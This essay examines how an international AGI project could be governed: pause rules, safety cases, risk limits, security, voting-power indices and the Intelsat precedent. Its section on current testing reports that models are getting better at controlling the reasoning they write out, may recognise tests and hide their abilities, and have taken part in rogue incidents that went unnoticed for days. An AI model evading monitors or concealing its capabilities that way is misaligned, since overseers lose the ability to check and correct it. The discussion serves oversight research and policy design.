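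Under the pause protocols, any technical employee could have a training run halted by contacting one designated officer. This officer would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee would then have to justify the halt in writing, perhaps within the hour, and longer pauses would need more senior approval. Toyota lets its factory workers stop the production line in a similar way.

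An act of Congress would give the real power to a board of civilian technical experts. The engineers would have to present the board with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. They would do this before and after the main training run, before staff used the model internally, and before the model received new permissions. Each approval would need a supermajority.

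Two further internal teams would check the project. Auditors would examine whether its safety practices worked, and risk monitors would have the sole job of estimating the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a separate team to make this estimate because people who must decide whether to go ahead may skew it to suit their decision.

A geopolitics division would track rival countries and prepare for crises such as stolen weights, a threat of war or a coup within the project. It would be independent of the builders, who could gain from exaggerating a rival's progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their own work less cautious. The hub would also have a research project on verifying treaties and a plan for AI that does AI research. The plan would cap how much AI could speed up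 research, because if research went 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it.

| Feature | In the US project | In a hub with many governments |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Warnings go to the board and the President | The duty to report carries over, but members must agree who hears first |
| Pauses | Any technical employee, or the President, can order a halt | The staff rule carries over; a treaty must name someone in place of the President |
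| Expert board | Congress gives it legal power | A treaty must do so, and settle who appoints the experts |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Partly modelled on US inspectors general | Carries over, with auditors from several countries |
| Geopolitics division | Tracks China and plans for crises | Hard to copy, since members may be spying on each other |
| Verification research | Outside the secret core, open to foreign partners | Carries over best |
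| Limits on automated research | The board sets them | Carries over unchanged |

Reporting is hard to transfer to a joint project. Any government warned that a model can do something dangerous also learns that the capability exists, and might want it. Telling only a few governments would be safer but would leave the other members voting on risks they don't know about. Whistleblowers also need new legal protection. Hastings-Woodhouse relies on American statutes and finds gaps even in those, so a treaty would have to protect an employee who reports to a foreign government.

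A project run by many governments might be easier to stop than one run by a single government. She assumes that an American project would aim to reach AGI before adversaries do, which makes abandoning the race hard. A hub that included the main rivals would have less reason to continue if its own evidence suggested it should stop.

### How the hub would decide on a bigger training run

No proposal sets out this procedure for an international hub, but the rules of Brundage and Hastings-Woodhouse are compatible enough to apply to an example. Suppose the engineers propose a training run with eight times the effective compute of the hub's best model.

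Before a training run, the hub would write a safety case, using evidence from the previous model because the new one wouldn't exist yet. The hub's safety teams would test the previous model, the auditors would look for flaws in the tests, and outside evaluators, such as the members' own AI institutes, would repeat the most important ones. The risk monitors would then estimate the chance of catastrophe. If the board approved the run, testing would continue during it. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. In a run that used eight times as much as the previous model, that would mean testing at two, four and eight times the old level. Google DeepMind's framework, which called for tests at every sixfold increase, would require only one set, three-quarters of the way through.

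Outside evaluators could only do this work if they saw the evidence. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes an arrangement, set up in October 2026, that a hub might copy. Six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, have offices at Anthropic and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risk, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted material. In a hub, auditors and a few evaluators could see everything, governments could see full conclusions with sensitive methods removed, and the public could see a version redacted on terms like those between Anthropic and METR.

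Any technical employee could stop the run briefly, and the board could stop it permanently. The run would need a supermajority of the board's votes to start, so a minority could block it.

Evaluators and member states could still disagree. Hastings-Woodhouse draws on a distinction, made in a 1983 US National Research Council report, between assessing a risk and deciding whether to accept it. Governments are entitled to decide which risks to accept, since their citizens bear the consequences, but wanting a model doesn't help them judge how dangerous it is. The members should therefore set a limit on acceptable risk before anyone proposes a training run, and leave experts to estimate the risk of each run. A government that wanted to proceed with a run above the limit would have to argue openly for a higher limit, and could not pressure evaluators to lower their estimate.

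The experts will also disagree. Suppose the members adopt a limit of 1 in 10,000 from the US nuclear regulator, which requires reactor designers to show that the yearly risk of a large core meltdown is lower than that. Three evaluators put the risk of the run at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100. The middle estimate is within the limit, but the average is about 1 in 300, more than 30 times the limit. Averaging seems the better rule for an irreversible disaster because it gives weight to the highest estimate. But it also lets one evaluator block the hub, which would suit a member with a secret project at home. Evaluators should at least have to defend their figures to each other before anyone averages them.

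A recent disagreement of this kind appears in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A company can treat this as a difference of opinion, but a hub's rules would have to state what follows from "plausibly crossed". The safer reading is that it counts as crossed, since an early warning is useful only if people act on it early.

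### What tests can show today

All of this assumes that somebody can tell whether a model is safe. METR's October 2026 review of another part of the same risk report gives reason for doubt. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so a deeper one might have found stronger or weaker evidence. But if limited capability is the main reason to think the risk is low, that reason weakens with every larger training run.

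Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists similar limits. Models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, their abilities might change suddenly with scale, and they may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Sudden changes are a particular problem for a safety case written before a training run, because it has to extrapolate from a smaller model to a larger one.

If tests beforehand are unreliable, the hub needs to detect a model's misbehaviour as it happens. Developers commonly have one AI system watch another, reading what it does and the reasoning it writes down. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this is getting harder. Newer models increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better able to control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. In the technical report behind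 these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the properties useful for monitoring are weakening faster than they expected. Oversight can fail at public bodies too. UK AISI had an incident in its own testing in 2026, and Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes a string of cases in which people took at least several days to notice the unwanted behaviour.

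Like Miotti, Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules would probably have to pause, and a hub that promised both strict oversight and rapid scaling would likely break one of those promises.

Pooling companies and countries could remove some obstacles to oversight that come from competition, most clearly secrecy between companies, though it wouldn't make a model's reasoning easier to read. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Inside a hub the other developers would be colleagues, so evaluators from every member could check that evidence, but the public still might not see it.

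Evaluators could also routinely compare models from several developers. METR has tried this once, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily, so any of them could withdraw.

A hub without close rivals might find it easier to keep a promise to stop. Anthropic's 2026 scaling policy dropped an earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if the company could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A company that others may overtake has a reason to want this flexibility. An exclusive hub would have much less reason to want it, and could also reject training methods that made a model more capable but harder to monitor.

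Member states could also choose the evaluators, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI now choose their own. But a hub might make evaluators less independent in another way. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a co-author of METR's November assessment received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone who receives such an offer to step aside. If the hub were the only place to work on frontier AI, evaluators who wanted to move into that work would have only one possible employer. Members could reduce the problem by paying evaluators from a separate budget and barring them from hub jobs for some years.

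### Tight security with an international staff

Outside scrutiny requires letting many people into the hub, which conflicts with the tight security and limited access needed to protect the weights. A staff drawn from dozens of countries makes this conflict harder to manage, since some employees will be under pressure from their governments to pass on what they learn.

Brundage would keep the weights secret but not the project as a whole, since hiding it would deprive the designers of criticism and make other countries suspect a race. He would also test dividing the hub's algorithmic secrets among separate groups, so that one leaker could give away only part of them.

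Suppose the hub's algorithms are two years ahead of everyone else's. At the 3.2-fold yearly gain in efficiency cited earlier, the hub can do about ten times as much with the same chips (3.2²). If four groups each hold an equal and independent share of that advantage, a leak from one group multiplies outsiders' efficiency by about 1.8 (the fourth root of 10.24), which moves them forward six months instead of two years.

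Auditors pose a security problem because they need to see across all the groups, which makes them the most valuable people for a foreign service to recruit. Anthropic faced a smaller version of this problem with METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company generally withholds the architecture of its models, because the evaluators may also work for other companies, and that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the evaluation team's work. A hub could similarly give a handful of auditors full access under strict conditions, accepting that a few more people would know the secrets because otherwise no one could check.

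If the NSA tested the hub's defences, it would know the weaknesses it found, and other members would reasonably wonder how it used that knowledge. Brundage concedes that there is a fine line between government help with security and capture by one country's security agencies. Mixed teams from several members would share the knowledge more fairly but would also reveal the weaknesses to more people.

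Some of the work is less sensitive. Hastings-Woodhouse would put verification research outside the secret core, with lighter security clearances, because every country gains if the technology works. Rival countries have cooperated on such research before. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested methods for monitoring nuclear tests.

An international staff is also a safeguard. Brundage wants it to be clear who can change a model's goals, and wants employees to speak up if they know the leadership has made a false claim. They are more likely to do so if they don't all answer to the same government. Dividing a model's weights among countries, or giving several countries kill switches, would add a physical barrier.

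### Whether a committee would decide badly

Another objection is that giving dozens of governments a vote would make decisions slower and worse. Approvals would take months, and the members would settle on whatever no member opposed. They might also trade favours, with one government approving a risky training run in return for a data centre.

If each of the four checkpoints took two weeks, a model would spend about eight weeks waiting for approval, roughly a quarter of the seven-month lead that three times as much compute might provide. A hub protected by a ban could easily accept this delay, but one that relied on its lead alone could not accept much more. The board could shorten the wait by reading drafts of a safety case while the engineers were still working.

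The main danger is stopping a run too slowly, which is avoidable because stopping doesn't need a committee. Any employee could be allowed to halt a run without much disruption from false alarms. If 2,000 technical employees each raised one false alarm every ten years, there would be 200 halts a year. At an hour each, they would take up about 2.3% of the year even if they all affected the same project. Sabotage is a more serious worry. To guard against it, Hastings-Woodhouse would require senior approval for pauses longer than an hour. She also mentions a milder version in which employees could only request a halt, and the auditors or risk monitors would rule on it quickly.

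A committee that meets on a fixed schedule would also fall behind if AI sped up research. METR concluded in its November assessment that progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, according to Mother Jones, while OpenAI found only a small increase at its own company. Tying reviews to compute and new capabilities, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, would make them more frequent when progress accelerated. The reviewers would still need enough time to do them properly.

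On bad compromises, Brundage thinks that some caution and some search for consensus are part of the purpose, and that the voting rules have to keep them from going too far. He would require wider agreement for higher-stakes decisions, and suggests that people chosen by lot, with no stake except humanity's survival, might make some of them. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board decide only whether a step is technically safe and leave strategy to others. This seems the more practical protection against vote-trading, because experts with a narrow question and no data centres to bargain over have little to trade. It would also leave governments to decide what the hub is for and who benefits from it, which they are bound to do slowly.

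## Vote share and voting power

A country's share of the votes in a hub would be a poor guide to its influence. Under simple majority rule, a member with 20% of the votes has no voting power if another member holds 52%. But if the other 80% is split equally among 200 small members who vote independently, the member with 20% decides nearly every vote, because the small members' votes for and against mostly cancel out. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, puts that member's share of the voting power at about 98%.

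Voting power here means how often a member's vote changes the outcome. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), where richer countries have more votes, uses the phrase for a country's share of the votes, so the term can be misleading in official documents.

### A hub with five members

In this example, a hub has five members, A to E, which hold 52, 20, 13, 10 and 5 of its 100 votes. A represents a dominant contributor, and its 52% is the share that MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought gives the United States. The decision threshold is the number of votes needed to pass a proposal. A group of members is a winning coalition if its votes reach the threshold, and a member of a winning coalition is critical if the coalition would fall below the threshold without that member.

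Under a simple majority, the threshold is 51 votes. A can pass any proposal with its own 52, while the other four have only 48 in total and can neither pass nor block anything. They are powerless members, meaning that none of them is critical in any winning coalition, so B has no more voting power with 20 votes than E has with 5.

A member can also be powerless when nobody has a majority. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, give the example of four members with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the three largest members have a majority together, but none of them can form one with only the smallest. The member with 2 votes therefore never changes the result, and the member with 6 has as much power as the one with 12.

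The standard real case of a member with a vote but no voting power is Luxembourg in the early European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. From 1958 to 1972 it had 1 of the 17 votes in the Council of Ministers, and a proposal needed 12 to pass. The other countries had 4 or 2 votes each, so their votes in favour could never add up to 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would matter. Mayer (2018), in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, shows that this textbook account holds only for proposals from the European Commission. Other proposals also needed the support of at least four countries. France, Germany and Italy had 12 votes together, so Luxembourg could pass such a proposal by joining them as the fourth country.

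### The Banzhaf index

If the hub raises its threshold to 67 votes, about two-thirds, A needs 15 more votes, which it can get from B alone or from any two of the others. That makes 12 winning coalitions.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 72 | A, B |
| A, B, C | 85 | A, B |
| A, B, D | 82 | A, B |
| A, B, E | 77 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 75 | A, C, D |
| A, C, E | 70 | A, C, E |
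| A, D, E | 67 | A, D, E |
| A, B, C, D | 95 | A |
| A, B, C, E | 90 | A |
| A, B, D, E | 87 | A |
| A, C, D, E | 80 | A |
| A, B, C, D, E | 100 | A |

A is critical 12 times, B four times, and C, D and E twice each, which makes 22 in all. The Banzhaf index is each member's share of this total:

βᵢ = ηᵢ ÷ (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

Here ηᵢ is the number of winning coalitions in which member *i* is critical, and *n* is the number of members. A's index is 12 ÷ 22, or 54.5%. B's is 4 ÷ 22, or 18.2%, and C, D and E each have 2 ÷ 22, or 9.1%.

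E, with 5 votes, now has as much voting power as C, with 13. Neither alone can give A the 15 votes it needs, but either can with one partner. C's 8 extra votes, which it presumably paid for, give it no additional power under this rule.

A has a veto because no coalition can win without it, but it can no longer act alone. A proposal fails when more than 33 votes oppose it, so B and any two of C, D and E can block A. C, D and E cannot block A without B, because they have only 28 votes together.

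The index is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who used the idea in 1965 to criticise weighted voting in legislatures. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace it to a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose, a geneticist and psychiatrist interested in how the new United Nations might vote. They also warn against a common misuse of it. The index gives each member's share of a total that changes with the voting rule, so a member's share can rise while its actual influence falls.

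This happens to E if the hub requires unanimity. Only the coalition of all five members then wins, and every member is critical in it, so E's index rises from 9.1% to 20%. But E's vote decides the outcome in only one of the 16 (2ⁿ⁻¹) ways the other four members can vote, compared with two at a threshold of 67. Its chance of changing a result therefore halves, from 12.5% to about 6%. This chance, ηᵢ ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹, is the absolute Banzhaf index, which is the index to use when comparing voting rules.

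### The Shapley-Shubik index

The game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced the other well-known measure in 1954 in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. In their model, members join a coalition one at a time, in random order. The member whose votes first bring the total to the threshold is pivotal, and a member's index is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

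Five members can join a coalition in 120 orders. In the order C, E, B, A, D, for example, the first three have 38 votes and A raises the total to 90, past the threshold of 67, so A is pivotal. A is pivotal in 78 orders (65%), B in 18 (15%), and C, D and E in 8 each (6.7%). The ranking is the same as with the Banzhaf index, but A's lead is larger because A completes every coalition that already holds at least 15 votes, even when it joins last.

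Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices measure different things. The Banzhaf index measures influence over whether a proposal passes. The Shapley-Shubik index began as a way to predict how players would divide a fixed prize, so it better fits decisions where the winners share something. A hub would make both kinds of decision. A vote on whether to start a dangerous training run has the same result for everyone, including those who opposed it, so the Banzhaf index is the better guide. The Shapley-Shubik index may be more useful for votes on which countries get the next data centres.

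The choice of index matters much more in a large body. For the member with 20% of the votes among 200 small members, the Shapley-Shubik index is about 25% and the Banzhaf index is 98%. Petróczy prefers the Banzhaf index for the IMF, citing earlier work in which the Shapley-Shubik index underestimated the largest member's influence in similar bodies. The 98% figure still calls for caution, because it depends heavily on the assumption that the 200 small members vote independently.

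### How the threshold moves power

Changing only the hub's threshold, with the votes divided as before, gives the following results. The percentages are Banzhaf indices, and some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Threshold | Winning coalitions, of 32 possible | A (52) | B (20) | C (13) | D (10) | E (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 16 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 | 14 | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
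| 67 | 12 | 54.5% | 18.2% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 68 | 11 | 52.4% | 23.8% | 14.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 75 | 9 | 42.9% | 23.8% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 4.8% |
| 85 | 5 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 20% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

When a decision needs 85 votes, B has as much power as A with well under half as many votes, because both have a veto. Raising the threshold from 67 to 68 nearly halves the power of D and E, because A, D and E together have exactly 67 votes. Negotiators could easily choose either number without noticing its effect on the smallest members.

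Voting power changes less abruptly in large organisations, but it still depends heavily on the threshold. Kurz (2016), in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, found that Banzhaf shares in the IMF were "rather sensitive" to it. Petróczy calculates that the United States, with 16.49% of the votes in the IMF's Board of Governors, has 23.26% of the power under a simple majority. At the 85% threshold that the IMF uses for some important decisions, it has 2.90%, the same as Japan and China, which have about 6% of the votes each. A 58% threshold would give the United States 16.93% of the power, close to its vote share.

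With an 85% threshold, the American share looks far too low for the only country that can block such a decision alone, because the index does not separate the power to prevent a decision from the power to bring one about. In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed measuring the two separately. The power to prevent action is the share of winning coalitions in which a member is critical. The power to initiate action is the share of losing coalitions that the member could turn into winning ones. In the five-member hub, A can block every decision at a threshold of either 67 or 85. But it could turn 12 of the 20 losing coalitions (60%) into winning ones at 67, and only 5 of 27 (about 19%) at 85.

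Leech (2002), in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, made the same calculation for the United States, which had 17.55% of the votes in 1999. Under simple majority voting, it could prevent or initiate a decision about 76% of the time. An 85% threshold raised its power to prevent decisions to 100% but cut its power to initiate them to about one in 80,000. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side in the negotiations that created the IMF, warned in 1943 that a high threshold would limit America's power to make changes as much as it would increase its power to stop them.

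Leech concluded that the IMF should decide everything by simple majority. That advice suits a hub poorly, because a lender that cannot act in a financial crisis has failed, while a hub that cannot agree on a larger training run still has its existing models. Deadlock would do serious harm only if unrestricted rivals were catching up. A and the other members could also reasonably disagree about the threshold. A gives up its freedom to act alone at any threshold above 52, but keeps its veto at every threshold.

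### What the founders have to settle

The threshold for passing a decision matters as much as the division of votes, and so does the list of decisions each threshold covers. Most draft rules have two thresholds. In MacAskill's proposal, most decisions need a simple majority, but listed major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

Suppose the five-member hub requires 67 votes to release model weights but only a simple majority to set the size of training runs. A could then decide alone how powerful the hub's models become, and the other members would have a say only in whether the weights are released. Such a limited say would be nearly worthless to a member that joined because it feared losing control of AI, whatever its vote share.

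Members will also disagree about whether a new question is on the list. If a simple majority settles these disputes, A can declare any decision minor and then make it alone. A could also bypass the threshold if a simple majority could change it, amend the list or issue new votes. All these powers need at least as much protection as the decisions they affect.

The effect of A's veto also depends on whether the proposal is to start a training run or to stop one. If starting a run takes 67 votes, A and its partners must win over enough other members to reach that number. If a run goes ahead unless 67 votes stop it, A can keep it going even when the other four members all vote to stop it. A cautious hub should require the high threshold to start or continue a run and far fewer votes to stop one.

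An alternative is to choose the threshold first and then set the votes to give each member its intended power. Leech does this by adjusting the votes repeatedly until the Banzhaf indices match a target. To have 17.55% of the power in the Board of Governors, the United States would need about 14% of the votes under a simple majority, but almost 70% at the 85% threshold. Governments would be unlikely to accept an allocation that changed so much with the threshold, and a hub with several thresholds would need a different allocation for each. It seems more practical to agree on vote shares that members can explain at home, and then test several thresholds with them.

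### What the indices leave out

Both indices ignore alliances. The Banzhaf index, for example, treats every combination of votes as equally likely. If A and B always vote together in the five-member hub, they have 72 votes, and C, D and E are powerless at a threshold of 67. If B, C, D and E form a bloc instead, their 48 votes can block any decision, and the bloc and A have equal power. A hub of the United States and its closest allies would probably look more like the first case, at least on security.

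Several researchers have tried to build such ties into the measure. Reynaud, Thimann and Gatarek (2007), in *Proximity and Linkages among Coalition Participants*, object that the Banzhaf index treats voters as symmetric and propose a measure based on links between IMF members. Petróczy describes a study by Aleskerov and colleagues that accounted for regional and economic ties. It found that, at an 85% threshold, the group of countries represented by the Netherlands had more power than the United States. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) adapts another index to standing alliances. Even without the alliances, that index gives only 77 of 188 IMF members any power. Such different results show that an index's reliability depends on its assumptions about who will vote with whom.

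Gelman and colleagues tested the coin-toss assumption on American and European elections and rejected it, because large electorates produce fewer close results than random voting would. This undermines Penrose's advice that a country's votes in a world assembly should rise with the square root of its population. Under his rule, a country of 100 million people would have 10 times the votes of a country of 1 million. Gelman and colleagues find that allocating votes in proportion to population, which would give the larger country 100 times as many, is basically fair. Their data concern citizens electing representatives, so they are weaker evidence of how governments would vote on a hub's board.

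Power indices also omit agenda-setting. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, argue that the indices cannot capture the advantage of whoever writes the proposal. Suppose only A may propose training runs. It can seek the 15 votes that are easiest to win, perhaps by offering D and E a data centre each, without consulting B or C. If an independent board writes the proposals, A still has 52 votes but much less control over what is put to a vote.

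Leech replies to this kind of criticism that the indices are tools for designing institutions, not for predicting real votes. A constitution has to work for decades, through changes of government and alliance that its authors cannot foresee, so it makes sense to ask how much power the rules alone give each member. A hub would do better to calculate power twice, once with every member independent and once with the alliances that seem likely at the start. If a member is powerless in the first calculation, the rules are unfair to it, but if it is powerless only in the second, the problem is political and better rules may not solve it.

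Finally, members have influence that doesn't come from votes. The IMF rarely holds formal votes, as Leech notes, and prefers to talk until its members agree. Vote shares still matter there because everyone knows how a vote would go. Members of a hub would also know who could manage without it. If A supplies most of the compute, it may win a decision by threatening to withdraw, even if it lacks the 67 votes to pass it. Small members may have threats of their own. MacAskill suggests that countries in the chip supply chain could refuse to sell the United States the machines used to make advanced chips, or supply China instead. A country with 5% of the votes and the only factory for an essential machine could have more influence than any voting power index would give it.

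## Votes by investment: Intelsat and the proposed "Intelsat for AGI"

Intelsat is the closest precedent for a hub that gives members votes in proportion to what they pay. The United States and 18 other countries, most of them European, set it up in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. By 1969 the satellites covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. MacAskill's design for AGI borrows Intelsat's name, its voting by investment and its promise to renegotiate the terms later.

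### Votes by telephone traffic

Each member of Intelsat had a quota, a percentage that set its votes and its share of the costs and the satellites. Negotiators based the quotas on expected use of the system, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. This suited the United States, the largest user. The estimate also counted long-distance domestic calls, so traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American quota further. The treaty put the total cost at $200 million, of which the United States owed $122 million and Vatican City, with a quota of 0.05%, owed $100,000.

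Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, puts the United States' share of Intelsat votes at 60.1% at the start, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. These figures are inconsistent. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% between them, and everyone else's quota shrank in proportion to make room, so the American share could fall to 83% of its starting level. Starting from 60.1%, that would be 49.9%. The treaty's annex, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 61.0%, and the 19 quotas add up to 100% only with that figure. The minimum is then 50.6%, so the United States would keep its majority however many countries joined.

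That majority was enough to decide ordinary matters in Intelsat's governing committee, so the United States held all the voting power on them by the Banzhaf index. To protect the allies, 14 kinds of decision required the votes in favour to exceed the largest member's own votes by at least 12.5 points. These included the type of satellite, budgets, contracts above $500,000, launches and the price of using the system. COMSAT, a private company created under a 1962 American law, held the American quota and managed the satellites for all members. Its pay was also on the list, so the United States could not set it alone.

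If the committee could not agree within 60 days on certain listed matters (the satellite type, budgets, contracts or launches needed to get the first global system working), the margin fell from 12.5 points to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points. Even with their support, the United States at first needed at least four points from Europe, but after 60 days it could go ahead with those three partners alone, even if every European member objected.

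| | At the start | With newcomers at their 17% limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European members | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |
| Votes needed for a listed decision | 73.5 | 63.1 |
| Votes needed after 60 days, where the lower margin applied | 69.5 | 59.1 |

New members weakened Europe more than they weakened the United States. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes and had seats on the committee, they could join Canada, Australia and Japan to give the United States the 12.5 points it needed, without any European votes.

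Still, a required margin above the largest member's quota can keep that member from deciding alone even if its quota grows past a fixed threshold. If the American quota had grown to 70%, the United States would still have needed 12.5 points from other members for a listed decision, whereas it could have met a two-thirds threshold alone. The committee seldom tested these voting rules because it made most of its decisions unanimously.

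### Why Washington shared control

The United States could have paid for the system itself. COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares in 1964, which equaled the treaty's estimate of the whole cost, and it had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed. Allies had not demanded a say. The United States committed to an international system before it consulted them, and had no serious plan for how the system would work.

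MacAskill and Hadshar trace the decision to the Cold War. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. One answer was a global satellite system, since the United States led in communications satellites but trailed in other areas. Officials wanted the system to reach developing countries before Soviet influence did, and a network imposed by the Americans would have made poor propaganda. They also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, whose planned satellites needed expensive ground stations and would mostly have served rich countries.

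In practice, the United States also needed some foreign consent. Other countries had to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them, and an international body in which every country had one vote allocated the radio frequencies.

The United States kept the Intelsat talks out of the United Nations because it expected that developing countries would want one vote each and that the Soviet Union might stall. It insisted on inviting Canada, Australia and Japan to balance the Europeans, who negotiated as a bloc. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology and settled for the best terms they could get. Talks with foreign governments took two years from start to signature.

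### The terms of 1973

To get favourable terms quickly, the United States agreed that they would be temporary and that members would negotiate permanent ones later. Under the permanent treaty, INTELSAT (1971), which took effect in February 1973, votes were still allocated by use, but no one on the new Board of Governors could cast more than 40% of them. The other governors divided any excess equally. If the American share by use was 50% on a board of 21, each of the other 20 governors gained half a percentage point, which mattered more to a small member than to the United Kingdom.

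A substantive decision now needed the support of either at least four governors together holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. With 40% of the votes, the United States could block the first route alone but not the second, because 17 governors on a board of 20 could overrule it and two allies. Within nine years, the United States had lost its power to decide ordinary matters alone and its veto over everything else.

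The treaty also created an assembly of governments and a separate meeting of signatories, the bodies that paid in, which were often telephone administrations. MacAskill and Hadshar describe voting in the meeting of signatories as weighted by use, but the treaty gives each signatory one vote. COMSAT lost management of the system in a transition that lasted until 1979. Intelsat remained a near-monopoly in international satellite communications for more than a decade, then lost business to regional systems and fibre-optic cables, and became a private company in 2001.

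### What satellites cannot show about AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar rightly call Intelsat a proof of concept for a joint project in a commercially and strategically important technology. But it is one case, and they chose it partly because it worked. It shows that a dominant country will share control when it wants something that only other countries can give.

Intelsat's example shows little about military technology. Communications satellites mattered to armed forces, but these forces built separate systems for their secret traffic, so the shared system did not have to include what they cared about most. Nobody can split a general-purpose AI model this way, because a model that can find flaws in a company's software can also find them in an enemy's. Intelsat also gave its members free access to inventions from the work it funded, but an AI hub that did the same would give out the knowledge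 it has to guard.

A satellite failure mainly harms the satellite's owners. Intelsat's members never had to decide whether a new AI model might escape their control, so Intelsat's history is no evidence that members who vote by investment will be cautious about that risk.

The monopoly also rested on US control of launches. Until 1979 Western Europe had no rocket of its own that could carry communications satellites to the high orbit Intelsat used, so anyone there who wanted a similar system had to ask Washington for a launch, and a 1965 presidential directive barred launches of non-Intelsat communications satellites from the United States. The United States does not have the same control in AI, because its allies control some of the equivalent bottlenecks for chips, most obviously ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan. MacAskill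 and Hadshar think this makes a deal more attractive to both sides but may slow the negotiations, because the allies can hold out for better terms.

Finally, governments had regulated telephone networks for half a century before Intelsat, whereas private companies own nearly all the chips that train frontier models. The potential profits from AGI are also far larger than Intelsat's. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that this makes agreement easier, because even a small share would be worth an enormous amount. But larger profits also increase the gains from cheating, which could cancel out this effect.

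### MacAskill's division of equity

MacAskill's January 2026 plan for Forethought has nine founding countries: five that already share intelligence (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that are essential to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Members would invest in the project, own equity and receive profits in proportion to their investment, and votes would be divided according to equity.

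| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later investors, who buy in stages | 23% | Countries yes, companies and individuals no |

A country is in good standing if it has kept to the project's limit on training runs and has not attacked members. Selling the 23% in stages would help pay for successive training runs. MacAskill would let companies buy because their money is useful and he wants businesses to accept the plan, but he would give them no votes so that governments see the project as more legitimate.

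It is unclear whether the 10% carries votes. Under the draft treaty, vote share is proportional to equity, which would include the 10%. But the draft also lists influence over decisions as a benefit that members receive and non-members in good standing do not, which suggests that the non-members' equity entitles them only to profits. The board also seats only countries with more than 1% of the investment. That rule might exclude even a founder, since New Zealand would have well under 1% if the eight divided their 15% according to the size of their economies.

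Most decisions need a simple majority. The draft treaty lists nine kinds of major decision that need two-thirds:

- which company gets the contract to develop AGI;
- limits on the values and rules that developers train into the AI, for example to stop it from being loyal to one country or person;
- when to deploy a model;
- when to release its weights;
- whether to pass the project's intellectual property to private companies;
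- whether to turn away a country that is willing to pay and obey the rules;
- whether a non-member is in good standing;
- amendments to the treaty;
- enforcement of the project's agreements.
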